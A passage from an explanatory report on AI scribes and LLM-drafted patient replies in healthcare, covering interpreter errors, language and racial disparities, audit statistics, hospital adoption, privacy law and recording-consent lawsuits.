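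In Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Finds How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor Responds*, Tang says it is understandable that style influences triage staff, since they have to judge urgency and complexity quickly. The study can't prove that style influences them, because the software sorted messages into only 20 topics, and within a topic a long message may describe a more complicated problem that needs the doctor. A nurse's reply can also be as good as a doctor's, and sometimes quicker.

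Two earlier studies make it less likely that the differences are harmless. *Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages by Patient Race and Ethnicity* (Tang, Mishuris and colleagues, 2024) found that Asian, Black and Hispanic patients got fewer replies from attending physicians and more from nurses than similar White patients. *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* (Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues, 2025), which covered 341,836 patients, found that Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than White patients to hear from anyone on the team within one business day. Patients who preferred Spanish were also less likely to hear back in that time than those who preferred English.

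An AI tool could reduce this bias by showing staff a short clinical summary of each message without the greeting or exclamation marks. It could also copy the bias if developers train it on past staff decisions about which messages to forward. A clinic can run a paired test on its triage staff as well as its software. To test the staff, the clinic would give half of them a message that begins "Dear Dr. Lee" and the other half the same message without the greeting, then compare how many in each group forward it.

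### Interpreters, accents and mixed languages

AI scribes face a harder task when the doctor and patient don't share a language. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five visits as an English-speaking doctor, a Spanish-speaking patient and an interpreter. The script included 20 interpreter mistakes. Of the two scribes tested, one copied 11 of these mistakes into its notes and the other copied 12.

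Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words were much more likely to reach the note than mistakes in interpreting the doctor's. One scribe copied 8 of the 10 patient mistakes and 3 of the 10 doctor mistakes, and the other copied 10 and 2. For instance, when a patient said in Spanish that he sometimes felt hot, the interpreter said "sweat", and both notes recorded sweating.

A doctor who speaks no Spanish would probably have made most of the same mistakes, because she understands only the interpreter. One scribe sometimes did better than such a doctor could. In one visit, the interpreter left out that a child wheezed at night, but the scribe's note included it, apparently drawing on the Spanish. The study doesn't show that scribes make interpreted visits less safe, because nobody wrote notes without a scribe for comparison.

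A note that correctly records what the doctor said can also hide an interpreter's dangerous mistake. In another visit, the doctor told the patient to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both scribes' notes recorded six, so by the study's definition neither scribe copied the error. But the patient went home with instructions that could lead to 6 grams of acetaminophen a day instead of 4, and anyone who read the chart would think the patient had been told the correct dose.

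Similarly, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, both possible signs of bleeding. The interpreter asked only about red blood, the patient said no, and both notes stated that the patient had neither. An auditor who follows only the English parts of the recording would find nothing wrong. Clinics that use scribes in interpreted visits therefore need auditors who understand both languages and compare what each person said with what the other heard. A scribe that can process both languages could make this comparison during the visit and warn the doctor of discrepancies, which might be more useful than the note.

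The study is small, and the students acted from a script. Rabotin and colleagues ran it in August 2025, so the products may have changed. They had only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the software transcribed the Spanish incorrectly or transcribed it correctly but prioritized the English.

Mixed-language visits also seem to cause problems. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) interviewed Dutch general practitioners who had tried a scribe. They reported that summaries tended to be poorer when patients switched between languages or when several people were in the room. The study included only 12 doctors and did not count errors separately for these visits. The researchers also interviewed patients but left out a few because of a language barrier, so the study provides little evidence of what those patients thought of the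 scribe.

The evidence that AI scribes perform worse on accented speech is weak. In the Veterans Health Administration's test, they scored lower on the two visits with accented speech, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the clearest failure came with background noise. A clinic could separate the effects of accent and noise with a paired test, in which speakers with different accents read the same script in the same quiet room.

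Such a test should also include people who speak slowly or with long pauses, for example after a stroke. Some speech recognition models generate text by predicting likely words, much as LLMs do, and can produce a fluent sentence when the recording contains only silence or noise. Made-up text can therefore appear more often in the transcripts of patients who pause often. Testers can find it by listening to the pauses in a recording and checking whether the transcript has words there.

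Developers can also build a scribe for the languages a clinic uses. In Riyadh, doctors usually talk to patients in Arabic and write their notes in English. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a scribe called Sahl AI in 55 real visits there. Reviewers listened to the recordings and rated the notes' accuracy at an average of 4.53 out of 5 for conversations mainly in Arabic and 4.77 for those mainly in English.

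The difference could be due to chance (*P* = .06), but 15 English visits are too few to show that the scribe works equally well in both languages. By the usual formula, the true gap could be anything from almost nothing to about half a point. Nearly all individual ratings were 4 or 5, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. Nobody assessed how much harm the errors could do. The developers trained the scribe on many Arabic dialects but did not compare its accuracy across them. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the scribe.

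### Replies in other languages

Many drafting tools have excluded messages that were not in English, as Stanford's pilot did. A clinic that wants to offer drafts for all patients can have the LLM write in the patient's language, or have it write in English and have the reply translated after a clinician approves it.

Writing directly in another language doesn't necessarily produce a worse answer. In *MIRA*, four of the five models, all but Llama 3.3 70B, left out less of the important content when they answered in Chinese than when they answered in English. The effect of language differed so much between models that a clinic can't assume a good result with one will hold for another. English and Chinese are among the languages with the most training text, so the result may not apply to Somali or Haitian Creole.

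Review is the greater difficulty, because a clinician can't check a draft she can't read. She could approve an English version and rely on the translation, but the translation can add errors that she never sees. For example, "once" is the Spanish word for eleven, so if a translation left "once" unchanged in "once a day", the instruction would mean eleven tablets a day.

Some clinics might check a translated reply by translating it back into English. This catches some mistakes but can miss others, because software that confuses two words in one direction may confuse them again in the other. A bilingual clinician or qualified translator should compare a sample of replies with the approved English text, checking every dose, every "not" and every instruction about when to seek help.

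### How many drafts to compare

Suppose a clinic reviews 200 drafts for English-speaking patients and 200 for patients who write in Spanish. It finds errors in 12 of the first group (6%) and 24 of the second (12%). The difference is 6 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/200) ≈ 0.0285

or 2.85 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result:

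6 ± 1.96 × 2.85 ≈ 0.4 to 11.6 points

The clinic can be fairly confident that Spanish speakers get worse drafts, but the true gap could be anywhere from less than half a point to nearly 12 points. The result is also fragile, because the interval would just reach zero if the Spanish-speaking group had 23 errors instead of 24.

If the true rates were 6% and 12%, a test of this size would find a statistically significant difference only slightly more than half the time. The clinic would need about 350 drafts per group for an 80% chance of finding one. "No significant difference" in a small test is therefore weak evidence that the tool treats both groups equally.

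A paired test can measure the difference more precisely with the same number of drafts. Suppose the clinic has a translator produce English and Spanish versions of 200 messages. The tool again makes errors in 12 English drafts and 24 Spanish ones, including 10 messages with errors in both languages. Two messages then have an error only in English and 14 only in Spanish. The difference is still 6 points, but the 95% interval narrows to about 2.2 to 9.8, because the two sets of messages no longer differ in how hard they are to answer.

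Random sampling rarely includes enough patients from small groups. According to HealthDay (2026), Black patients sent 3.7% of the threads at Mass General Brigham, so a random sample of 400 threads would include about 15 from Black patients. If the tool made errors in 12% of those drafts, reviewers would expect to find only about two drafts with errors. The clinic therefore has to sample a fixed number of messages from each group, as it does for urgent messages.

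Comparing many groups creates the opposite problem of finding gaps that don't exist. If a clinic compared ten groups with English speakers and the tool treated all of them equally, the chance of finding at least one apparent gap could be as high as about 40%. The clinic can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which comparisons matter most and by repeating the test on new messages when it finds a gap.

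The same people should review the drafts for all groups wherever possible. Fox's audit of scribes showed that reviewers can differ in strictness even with the same instructions. If a stricter reviewer checked only the Spanish drafts, the clinic could find a large gap in quality even if the drafts were equally good. Bilingual reviewers can avoid this by rating the drafts in both languages.

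## Working out when the tools widen health inequalities

An AI tool can help two groups of patients and still widen the gap between them if it helps one more than the other. This can happen when one group gets worse drafts, but also when the drafts are equally good.

### Five conditions and a formula

Under-served patients are groups with poorer access to care or poorer care, for instance because of income, language, race, disability or place. Other things being equal, a tool widens the gap between them and better-served patients if:

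- it reaches fewer of them
- they benefit less from each draft
- their drafts contain more errors
- clinicians miss more of those errors
- the clinic spends the time it saves on other patients

For draft replies, a group's net benefit per question to the clinic is

N = A × (B − E × M × H) + S

A is the share of the group's questions that get an AI-drafted reply, and B is the benefit of a draft. E is the share of drafts with a serious error, M is the share of those errors that clinicians miss, and H is the harm from each missed error. S is the group's gain from the time the clinic saves. The formula also works for AI scribes, with visits in place of questions.

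The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a draft gives a patient 10 points of benefit, 5% of drafts have a serious error, clinicians miss 60% of these errors, and each missed error does 100 points of harm. The average net benefit is then 10 − 0.05 × 0.60 × 100 = 7 points per draft. If 80% of questions get a draft, the average net benefit is 0.80 × 7 = 5.6 points per question. Each row below changes one condition.

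| What differs | Better-served patients | Under-served patients | Gap grows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Only 40% of under-served patients' questions get a draft | 5.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Their drafts are worth 6 points | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 15% of their drafts have an error | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Clinicians miss 90% of their errors | 5.6 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Better-served patients get all the saved time, worth 2 points | 7.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

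The gap grows in the second row because fewer under-served patients get the drafts, even though the drafts are equally good for both groups. In the fourth row, both groups have the same access, and errors widen the gap. Under-served patients gain something in every row, so a clinic that asked only whether the tool helped them would miss the growing gap. Withdrawing the tool would remove the gap but leave both groups worse off, so it is usually better to fix whatever limits the under-served group's benefit.

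A clinic should check the error rate for a group before extending the tool to more of its members. If 25% of the group's drafts had an error, the average draft would leave a patient 5 points worse off. Doubling access from 40% to 80% would then double the group's loss, from 2 points per question to 4.

The points also depend on a value judgment about how much convenience offsets one serious error. If a serious error subtracted 50 points instead of 100, unequal access would widen the gap by 3.4 points and unequal errors by 2.4, reversing their order in the table.

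### Who writes to the clinic

Draft replies mainly help patients who write through a portal. Richwine (2025) reports in *Individuals’ Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024* that 65% of US adults had used online access to their records in the past year, up from 25% in 2014. Another 13% had been offered access but had not used it. The survey's response rate was only 27%, and people who use portals may be more willing to answer surveys.

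In the 2022 round of the survey, 81% of White respondents said a provider had offered them access to a portal, compared with 73% of Black and 62% of Hispanic respondents, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce. The shares who used one were 70%, 60% and 57%. The gap between White and Hispanic respondents was wider for offers than for use, which suggests that clinics could close part of the gap by offering everyone access. Encouragement may also help. In 2024, 87% of people whose provider encouraged them to use a portal did so, compared with 57% of those who were not encouraged, though providers may encourage patients who already seem likely to use one.

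Poor internet access is another barrier. *Satisfaction With Internet Access, Cancer Information-Seeking, and Digital Health Technology* found that people dissatisfied with their home internet had about half the odds of using a portal. But clinics shouldn't assume that poorer patients are offline. A September 2025 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that majorities at every level of income and education had used a health care app or website in the past year. That use includes booking appointments, which is easier than describing a symptom in writing.

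The differences are larger for writing messages. Rotenstein and colleagues studied 795,170 patients who had a primary care visit at Mass General Brigham in 2021. At least one message was sent by 44.4% of patients who preferred English and 17.1% of those who preferred Spanish. The share was 45.5% for patients with commercial insurance and 28.7% for those with both Medicare and Medicaid, the public programmes for older or disabled people and for people with low incomes. Even if a tool drafted equally good replies in both languages, it would be less than half as likely to reach patients who prefer Spanish.

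Some patients can't get past a patient portal's login page because they can't read it. Chen, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Language Barriers and Access to Hospital Patient Portals in the US*, checked the portals of 511 hospitals in counties where many residents speak English less than very well. The login page was only in English at 29.4% of the hospitals, and only 4.7% had one in the county's most common language after English and Spanish. Hospitals in counties with a higher share of these residents were no more likely to offer a second language. Drafting replies in Vietnamese will help few Vietnamese speakers if they can't read the login page.

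Relatives can write messages for patients who can't. Richwine reports that the share of caregivers who used their care recipient's portal rose from 24% in 2020 to 51% in 2024. Stanford's pilot excluded messages from these proxies, so a tool with the same rule could leave out many of the patients who most depend on help.

### Slower replies before AI

Among patients who do write, some groups are less likely to get a prompt reply. Rotenstein and colleagues measured how often someone on the care team replied within one business day. The table shows how many percentage points lower this rate was for the first group in each row.

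| Groups compared | Unadjusted | Adjusted for patient, neighbourhood and time | Also adjusted for clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Hispanic and White | 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Spanish and English | 10.4 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Medicaid and commercial insurance | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Medicare with Medicaid and commercial insurance | 9.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

The median wait for a first reply was 8.4 hours for patients who preferred Spanish and 4.0 hours for those who preferred English. Adjusting for message topic changed the results little.

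Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinics that see more under-served patients have fewer staff, or have routines less suited to quick replies. This fits the figures for Hispanic patients, whose gap shrinks by more than half when patients are compared within the same clinic. Differences between clinics explain much less of the gap for Medicaid patients, who wait longer than commercially insured patients even at the same clinic. Giving the slowest clinics more staff or better tools would therefore probably close only part of the gap.

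These figures show the inequality in one health system during the pandemic, before LLMs drafted replies. If the best-staffed clinics adopt drafts first and the drafts speed up replies, the gap will grow.

### Which hospitals have the tools

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) covers the 2,784 US hospitals that used Epic in June 2025. The Emory University researchers found that 62.6% of these hospitals had adopted an AI scribe. The table shows adoption adjusted for other differences between hospitals.

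| Lower adoption | Higher adoption |
|---|---|
| For-profit: 28.8% | Nonprofit: 70.2% |
| Government-owned: 45.0% | Nonprofit: 70.2% |
| Outside metropolitan areas: 54.3% | In metropolitan areas: 64.7% |
| Midwest: 54.9% | South: 69.5% |
| Lowest quarter of operating margins: 58.0% | Highest quarter: 67.6% |
| Fewer low-income patients: 57.8% | Many low-income patients: 64.3% |
| Lowest quarter of workload per employee: 61.7% | Highest quarter: 73.1% |

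Rural, government-owned and financially weak hospitals were less likely to have adopted AI scribes, which would widen inequalities if scribes improve care. But the busiest hospitals and those that qualify for extra federal payments because they treat many low-income patients were more likely to have adopted them. Yang and Graetz counted a hospital as an adopter if its health system had a scribe or was installing one, so fewer hospitals may have been using one than they counted.

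Hospitals without Epic are probably further behind. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals with any EHR. They found that 73% of hospitals used AI scribes and 42% used AI-generated portal messages. After adjustment, hospitals with Epic were 20 percentage points more likely than others to use generative AI, and those in a multi-hospital system were 16 points more likely than independent ones. Hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 5.5 points less likely to use it than the rest.

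Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, did not clearly lag in using generative AI, although they did in using older predictive tools. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the digital divide may be narrowing. But their analysis adjusts for each hospital's EHR, which may be the main obstacle to adoption. In the previous year's survey, 48.8% of hospitals with Epic used generative AI within their EHR, compared with 3.0% of those with CPSI/Evident, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). Without adjustment, 24.0% of critical access hospitals used it, compared with 34.7% of others. The unadjusted gap matters for equity because patients at a small hospital miss out whether the cause is its location or its software.

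Use can also be uneven within a hospital that has the tool. Doctors in Stanford's emergency department used an AI scribe in 18.2% of 10,344 visits, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. The median patient age was 38 in those visits and 41 in the others. The difference is small, but a health system could make the same comparison by language, insurance and disability.

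### Community clinics and rural hospitals

Some clinics for low-income patients already use AI scribes. Signature Health, an Ohio community health centre with about 30,000 patients, adopted AI to reduce paperwork, according to its project partner, OCHIN (2026). TechTarget's *How an FQHC is using ambient AI to reduce clinician burden* reports that Neighborhood Healthcare in California, which serves nearly 100,000 patients a year, expanded its use of a scribe after a successful pilot. Healthcare Innovation's *AI Scribes ‘Stop the Bleeding' With Documentation for Behavioral Health* reports that Hawse Health in rural West Virginia uses one to help its 13 behavioural health therapists with their notes.

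Physicians at a 25-bed hospital in Montana reported less after-hours charting with a scribe, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *3 ways rural hospitals are using AI to boost access*. These accounts show that small and poorly funded organisations can use the tools, but they are weak evidence of how well the tools work there. They are success stories from the organisations or their partners, and clinics that tried a scribe and gave up are less likely to publicise it.

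Such clinics may also need different features. The California Health Care Foundation (2025) reports that many AI products were not designed for these clinics. One clinic leader it quotes considers automatic switching between two languages critical in a scribe, since patients often mix Spanish and English. A clinic that buys a cheaper scribe without this feature could get worse notes for many of its patients.

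American adoption figures are a poor guide to adoption in lower-income countries, where many clinics still keep paper records. Those clinics can't use a drafting tool that runs inside an EHR. They might be able to use a scribe that runs on a phone, but only if it recognises the local languages and staff have time to check its notes.

### Benefit, errors and review

Patients who can use a tool may not benefit equally from it. AI-drafted notes about test results, for example, help only patients who open them. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* describes a study in which 33% of Black patients viewed their laboratory results online, compared with 51% of White and 58% of Asian patients. Most of the evidence that AI scribes are beneficial comes from visits in English. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, 63 of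 the 78 consultations were in English, which left too few in other languages to show whether the modest time savings also occurred in those.

The evidence of unequal errors is better, at least in speech recognition. *Beyond Time Saved: Implementation, Equity, and the Utility Threshold for Nursing AI Scribes* describes a test on recordings of nurses' home visits in which all four speech recognition systems performed significantly worse for Black patients than for White patients. A scribe's LLM might repair some of these errors or add to them, so the finished notes need testing too. Van Linschoten and colleagues interviewed 12 general practitioners in the Netherlands. The doctors noticed no difference in scribes' summaries by patients' age, background or education, but impressions from so few doctors can't rule one out.

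Health systems seldom publish such comparisons. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, examined six prominent evaluations of scribes in routine use and found that none reported results by language and demographic group. The sample was small and hand-picked, and the organisations may have made comparisons they did not publish. Ekstrom recommends auditing a scribe in stages, first checking the transcript for errors by language, accent and dialect, then checking whether the software attributed each remark to the right speaker, and finally checking the note for omissions. This would also show which part of the software to fix.

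There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians miss more errors in drafts for under-served patients. Clinicians in short-staffed clinics have less time to check drafts, and many can't read a draft in the patient's language. In the study by Tang and colleagues, nurses answered more of the messages from minority patients. Nurses might catch fewer clinical errors than physicians, or more if they read the drafts more carefully. A clinic could test this by having nurses and physicians review drafts with the same planted errors.

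### Where the saved time goes

A clinic can use the time AI tools save for shorter working days, longer visits or more patients. In a multisite study cited in the American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), AI scribe use was associated with 0.49 more visits per clinician per week, or 49 more per 100 clinicians.

The effect on the gap depends on who gets those visits. At Mass General Brigham in 2021, about 13% of primary care patients had Medicaid, alone or with Medicare. If a similar health system shared the 49 visits in proportion, about six would go to these patients, and the gap would stay the same. The gap would widen if all 49 went to commercially insured patients, who usually bring in more money, and narrow if more than six were reserved for Medicaid patients.

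PHTI (2025), an institute that evaluates health technology, notes that scribes could increase the revenue from each visit rather than the number of visits. The extra revenue would help under-served patients only if the organisation spent it on services for them, such as interpreters.

A clinic can also use the time it saves to make up for unequal access. In the invented example, under-served patients gained 2.8 points less because fewer of their questions got a draft. If the clinic used the saved time to telephone these patients, and the calls added 3 points per question, they would gain slightly more than the better-served group, even though they would still get fewer drafts.

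### How the tools could narrow gaps

The tools could help under-served patients more than others, because these patients often wait longer, receive messages they can't easily read, and attend clinics that are short of staff. So far, researchers have tested only parts of this argument.

| Possible gain | Measured | Only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Faster replies | Turnaround at Columbia was 8.6% longer after the tool's launch | Drafts will shorten the longest waits |
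| Plain language | Prompts can make answers easier to read by formula | Patients will understand the replies and act on them |
| Replies in other languages | Four of five models left out less in Chinese than in English | Clinicians can check the replies, and more patients will write |
| Relief for short-staffed clinics | Burnout fell in several scribe trials | Community clinics will keep more staff and see patients sooner |

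The claim that drafts speed up replies currently has the weakest support. Columbia's result gives no reason to expect faster replies, though it doesn't prove that drafts slow them. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that drafts in other languages could reduce delays, but they also warn that translations may be poor and that different groups may get different answers. A Spanish draft saves the patient time only if someone who can check it is available soon.

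Translation could still bring a large benefit to each patient it reaches. Suppose a draft in the patient's own language were worth 15 points instead of the 10 in the invented example. With equal access and errors, the under-served group would gain 9.6 points per question and the better-served group 5.6, narrowing the gap by 4 points. But if only 40% of the under-served group's questions got a draft, that group would gain 4.8 points, and the gap would widen by 0.8 points. Health systems that want translated drafts to reduce inequality also need to help patients log in and send questions.

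Relieving staff may be the most promising way for the tools to narrow health inequalities, because it can help patients who never use a portal. If having an AI scribe keeps one of a rural clinic's three doctors from leaving, the clinic keeps a third of its appointments, whereas a large city hospital could replace that doctor more easily. A panel description from AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, makes a similar point about staff retention in clinics for low-income patients. It adds that the risks differ there too, because patients often have complex illnesses and speak many languages.

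A health system can test whether draft replies narrow the gaps in how quickly its patients get answers. It could take its ten slowest clinics, start the tool in five of them at random, and wait six months before starting it in the rest. If Spanish-speaking and Medicaid patients at the first five clinics began to get quicker replies than those at the other five, the tool would be the likely reason. The health system could then compare their improvement with that of English-speaking and commercially insured patients at the same clinics to see whether the gap had narrowed.

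## Protecting privacy and telling patients about AI

AI drafting tools send patients' words to companies that most patients have never heard of. Before buying a tool, a health system needs to know what data each company keeps and what patients must be told or asked.

### Where the data goes

Suppose the patient whose new blood pressure tablet makes her dizzy writes to her clinic about the dizziness, and her latest clinical note is about depression. If the prompt for the draft reply includes that note, the company that runs the LLM (Microsoft, in the first pilots) receives it too. Including less of her record in the prompt would protect her privacy but make omissions in the draft more likely.

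When a doctor uses an AI scribe, the vendor receives a recording of everything anyone says in the room. If a patient mentions that her son is in trouble with the police, the doctor would probably leave that out of the note, but the recording would still include it in her own voice.

| Where the data is | What is there | What the health system should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's phone | Recording | Does a copy stay on the phone after the upload? |
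| Scribe vendor | Recording, transcript, draft note | When does the vendor delete each one, including backups? Which employees can listen? |
| Drafting software | Prompt with parts of the record | Does the template fetch more than a reply needs? |
| Model provider | Prompt and draft | Does the provider log them, and can its staff read the logs? |
| Vendor's development data | Transcripts or notes without identifiers | Can the vendor train models on them, and can the health system refuse? |
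| EHR | Unsent drafts, final reply or note | Who can open the unsent drafts? |

At every point, the health system should also ask who would report a breach, to whom and how quickly.

A common retention period is 30 days. CPCMG, a medical group that uses the scribe Abridge, tells patients that it deletes recordings and transcripts after 30 days. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service kept prompts and drafts for up to 30 days to detect abuse, according to a Microsoft employee's answer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025). If the software flags a possible violation, Microsoft staff may read a sample. Customers can avoid this storage only with Microsoft's approval, so a hospital should ask whether its EHR vendor has that approval.

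A change of model can affect whether patient data is retained. OpenAI reserves the right to exclude a model from its zero-retention option for particular customers after telling them in writing. It would then keep their content in encrypted logs, which its staff could not read unless the law required it. A hospital should therefore ask about retention again whenever its vendor switches models.

Companies also differ in whether they train AI models on customers' data. Microsoft promises in *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* not to give customers' prompts to OpenAI or use them to improve OpenAI's models. That promise does not bind a scribe vendor that develops its own models. Abridge is building one with the chipmaker NVIDIA from de-identified clinical data, according to mHealthSpot's *Abridge launches a patient-centered AI platform*. CPCMG tells patients that Abridge uses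 their data only to document the visit, but adds that de-identified data may be used for research and development. Many patients would probably see documentation and research and development as different uses.

Deleting recordings early limits what a hacker can steal, but it also removes the evidence auditors need to find errors in notes. A hospital could keep a small sample of recordings from consenting patients on its own servers and have the vendor delete the rest within days.

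### What HIPAA covers

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers protected health information, meaning identifiable health data that providers, insurers and their contractors hold. If an AI vendor signs a business associate agreement, a hospital can share this data with the vendor without asking each patient for permission. In this contract, the vendor promises to safeguard the data, use it only as the contract and the law allow, and report breaches. It must also get the same promises from its subcontractors, such as the company that runs the LLM.

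HIPAA sets no deletion date for recordings, and the signed agreement does not count as a patient's consent to being recorded. The vendor may also be able to remove identifiers from the data and use it for its own products, if the contract permits.

HIPAA's deadlines for reporting breaches are long. A vendor must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. The hospital then usually has up to 60 days to tell patients. If both took the full 60 days, a patient might learn about a stolen recording 120 days after the vendor did. The hospital can shorten the wait by requiring the vendor to report within a few days.

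### Why removing names is not enough

Under HIPAA, a company can de-identify data in two ways. It can remove 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, phone numbers, most places smaller than a state, exact dates linked to the patient, and voice prints, but it must also not know of any way to identify the patient from what is left. Or it can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

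Suppose a transcript has no name but shows that the patient is a woman, lives in a town of 20,000 people and was born on 3 March 1961. If the town's residents are spread evenly over 80 years of birth dates and two sexes, there are about

80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400

possible combinations. The chance that none of the other 19,999 residents shares hers is

(1 − 1/58,400)¹⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.71

So anyone with a list of the town's birth dates could identify about seven in ten residents. Removing the date and the town would solve this, but conversations contain clues that no list of identifiers covers. For example, "I'm the only midwife on the island" could identify the speaker without a name, date or number. Software that searches for identifiers can also miss some, especially if the speech recognition has misspelled a name.

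### UK and EU law

The UK and the EU have very similar data protection laws, both based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They apply to nearly every organisation that handles personal data, whereas HIPAA applies only to certain health organisations and their contractors.

| Matter | HIPAA | UK and EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Data without names | Outside the law if it meets the de-identification standard | Still protected if someone could reasonably link it to a person |
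| Before launch | The hospital must analyse security risks | The hospital must also assess the wider risks to patients if they are likely to be high |
| Vendor's own use of data | Depends largely on the contract and on de-identification | The vendor needs its own legal basis if it decides how to use personal data |
| After a breach | Patients hear within 60 days of discovery | The regulator usually hears within 72 hours, and patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
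| Copies for patients | Records used to make decisions about them | Most personal data the organisation still holds, including recordings |

The law allows European hospitals to use health data for care without relying on patients' consent, so consent is not usually their legal basis, but they still have to tell patients what they do with the data. A British patient who agrees to an AI scribe is therefore mostly exercising a choice that the clinic offers, and the clinic has to meet its other legal duties whether or not she agrees.

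American patients may not be able to get an AI scribe's recording of their visit. A judge in Washington State ruled that a patient had no right to such a recording, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The judge reasoned that the audio served administrative purposes and was similar to handwritten notes. Other courts need not follow this trial court ruling, but a patient who can't hear the recording will find it hard to prove that the note is wrong.

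### Staff who use consumer chatbots

A hospital with a careful vendor contract can still lose control of patients' data through its own staff. Suppose a nurse thinks a reply to the dizzy patient is too technical, pastes it into a free chatbot on her phone and asks for plainer wording. The chatbot's developer has no business associate agreement with the hospital. If the text identifies the patient, the nurse has probably broken HIPAA's rules, even if nobody at the company reads it, and the hospital may have to report a breach.

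The hospital also can't control what happens to the conversation afterward. Depending on the settings, the company may use it to train models, and deleting it may not remove it immediately. In 2025, for example, a federal court in a copyright case temporarily ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

There is little good evidence on how often staff do this. Paubox's *Sutter and Memorial Care face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits* cites the company's own figure that 95% of health organisations report staff using AI tools in email. But Paubox sells secure email to health organisations, so it benefits from alarming figures, and using AI in email doesn't necessarily involve patients' data.

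A ban alone is unlikely to work, because the nurse had a sensible reason for wanting help. A hospital can give staff an approved chatbot covered by a business associate agreement and block others on its network. It should explain that chatbots from the same company can differ in whether they are covered, since the company may sell a version with an agreement and offer a free one without.

### Consent to recording

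Federal law generally allows a recording if one person in the conversation agrees, so the doctor's agreement may be enough. About a dozen states, including California, Pennsylvania and Washington, require everyone's consent for private conversations. In those states, a clinic needs consent from the patient and anyone else in the conversation, such as a relative or a telephone interpreter.

In some settings, a patient's consent may not be enough to permit recording. Vermont's telehealth laws prohibit it, according to *H.84 Recording Telehealth Visits with Consent* (Green, 2026), a presentation for the state's hospital association. In March 2026, legislators were considering a bill on recording telehealth visits with the patient's consent.

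Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (a campaign group unrelated to the EHR vendor Epic), argues that clinics should ask for this consent separately from their other paperwork and let patients withdraw it. "Once every 10 years is not enough," she said in EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026).

Clinics also have to give patients accurate information. UCHealth, a Colorado health system, explains in *Automated appointment notes from your provider* that Abridge makes a recording. The health system also promises, "Your conversations will never be shared outside of your health record." A patient could easily take this to mean no outside company receives the recording. A clearer version would be: "A company called Abridge will record this visit and write a draft note for me. It deletes the recording after 30 days. You can say no, and I'll take notes myself."

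### Lawsuits over AI scribes

In late 2025, Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in a proposed class action. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) reports that Saucedo learned about the recording only when he read the notes from his July appointment. He alleges that Sharp never told patients they were being recorded, and that its vendor, Abridge, automatically added statements to their charts saying they had been advised and had consented. According to the lawsuit, the clinic apologised and told him the recording could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month.

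If Saucedo is right about the charts, the statement of consent in them was false. A hospital can prevent this by leaving the consent field blank for the clinician to fill in after asking the patient.

The potential damages are very large. Saucedo's lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, and they cite a state law that allows $5,000 per violation, according to ArcaMax. One violation per patient would come to

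100,000 × $5,000 = $500 million

Sharp would owe far less if many patients had consented, or if the court rejected the claims or refused to let the case cover everyone. The case was still open in April 2026, when eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reported on it. Abridge's website gave clinicians a script for asking permission, so the dispute is partly about whether they used it.

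That month, three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare, also over Abridge. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges violations of California's recording law, its medical confidentiality law and the federal Wiretap Act. Under the confidentiality law, a patient can claim $1,000 for a negligent release of medical information without showing harm. The complaint also alleges, "upon information and belief" and so far without proof, that people outside the health systems may access the recordings for purposes such as improving the model.

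The law firm Alston & Bird points out that complying with HIPAA is not a complete defence, because the patients are suing under other laws. The patients argue that the violation happens at the moment of recording, so strong encryption and prompt deletion would not undo it. The firm also notes that Abridge is not a defendant, so a hospital can be the only defendant in a case about a product that another company designed.

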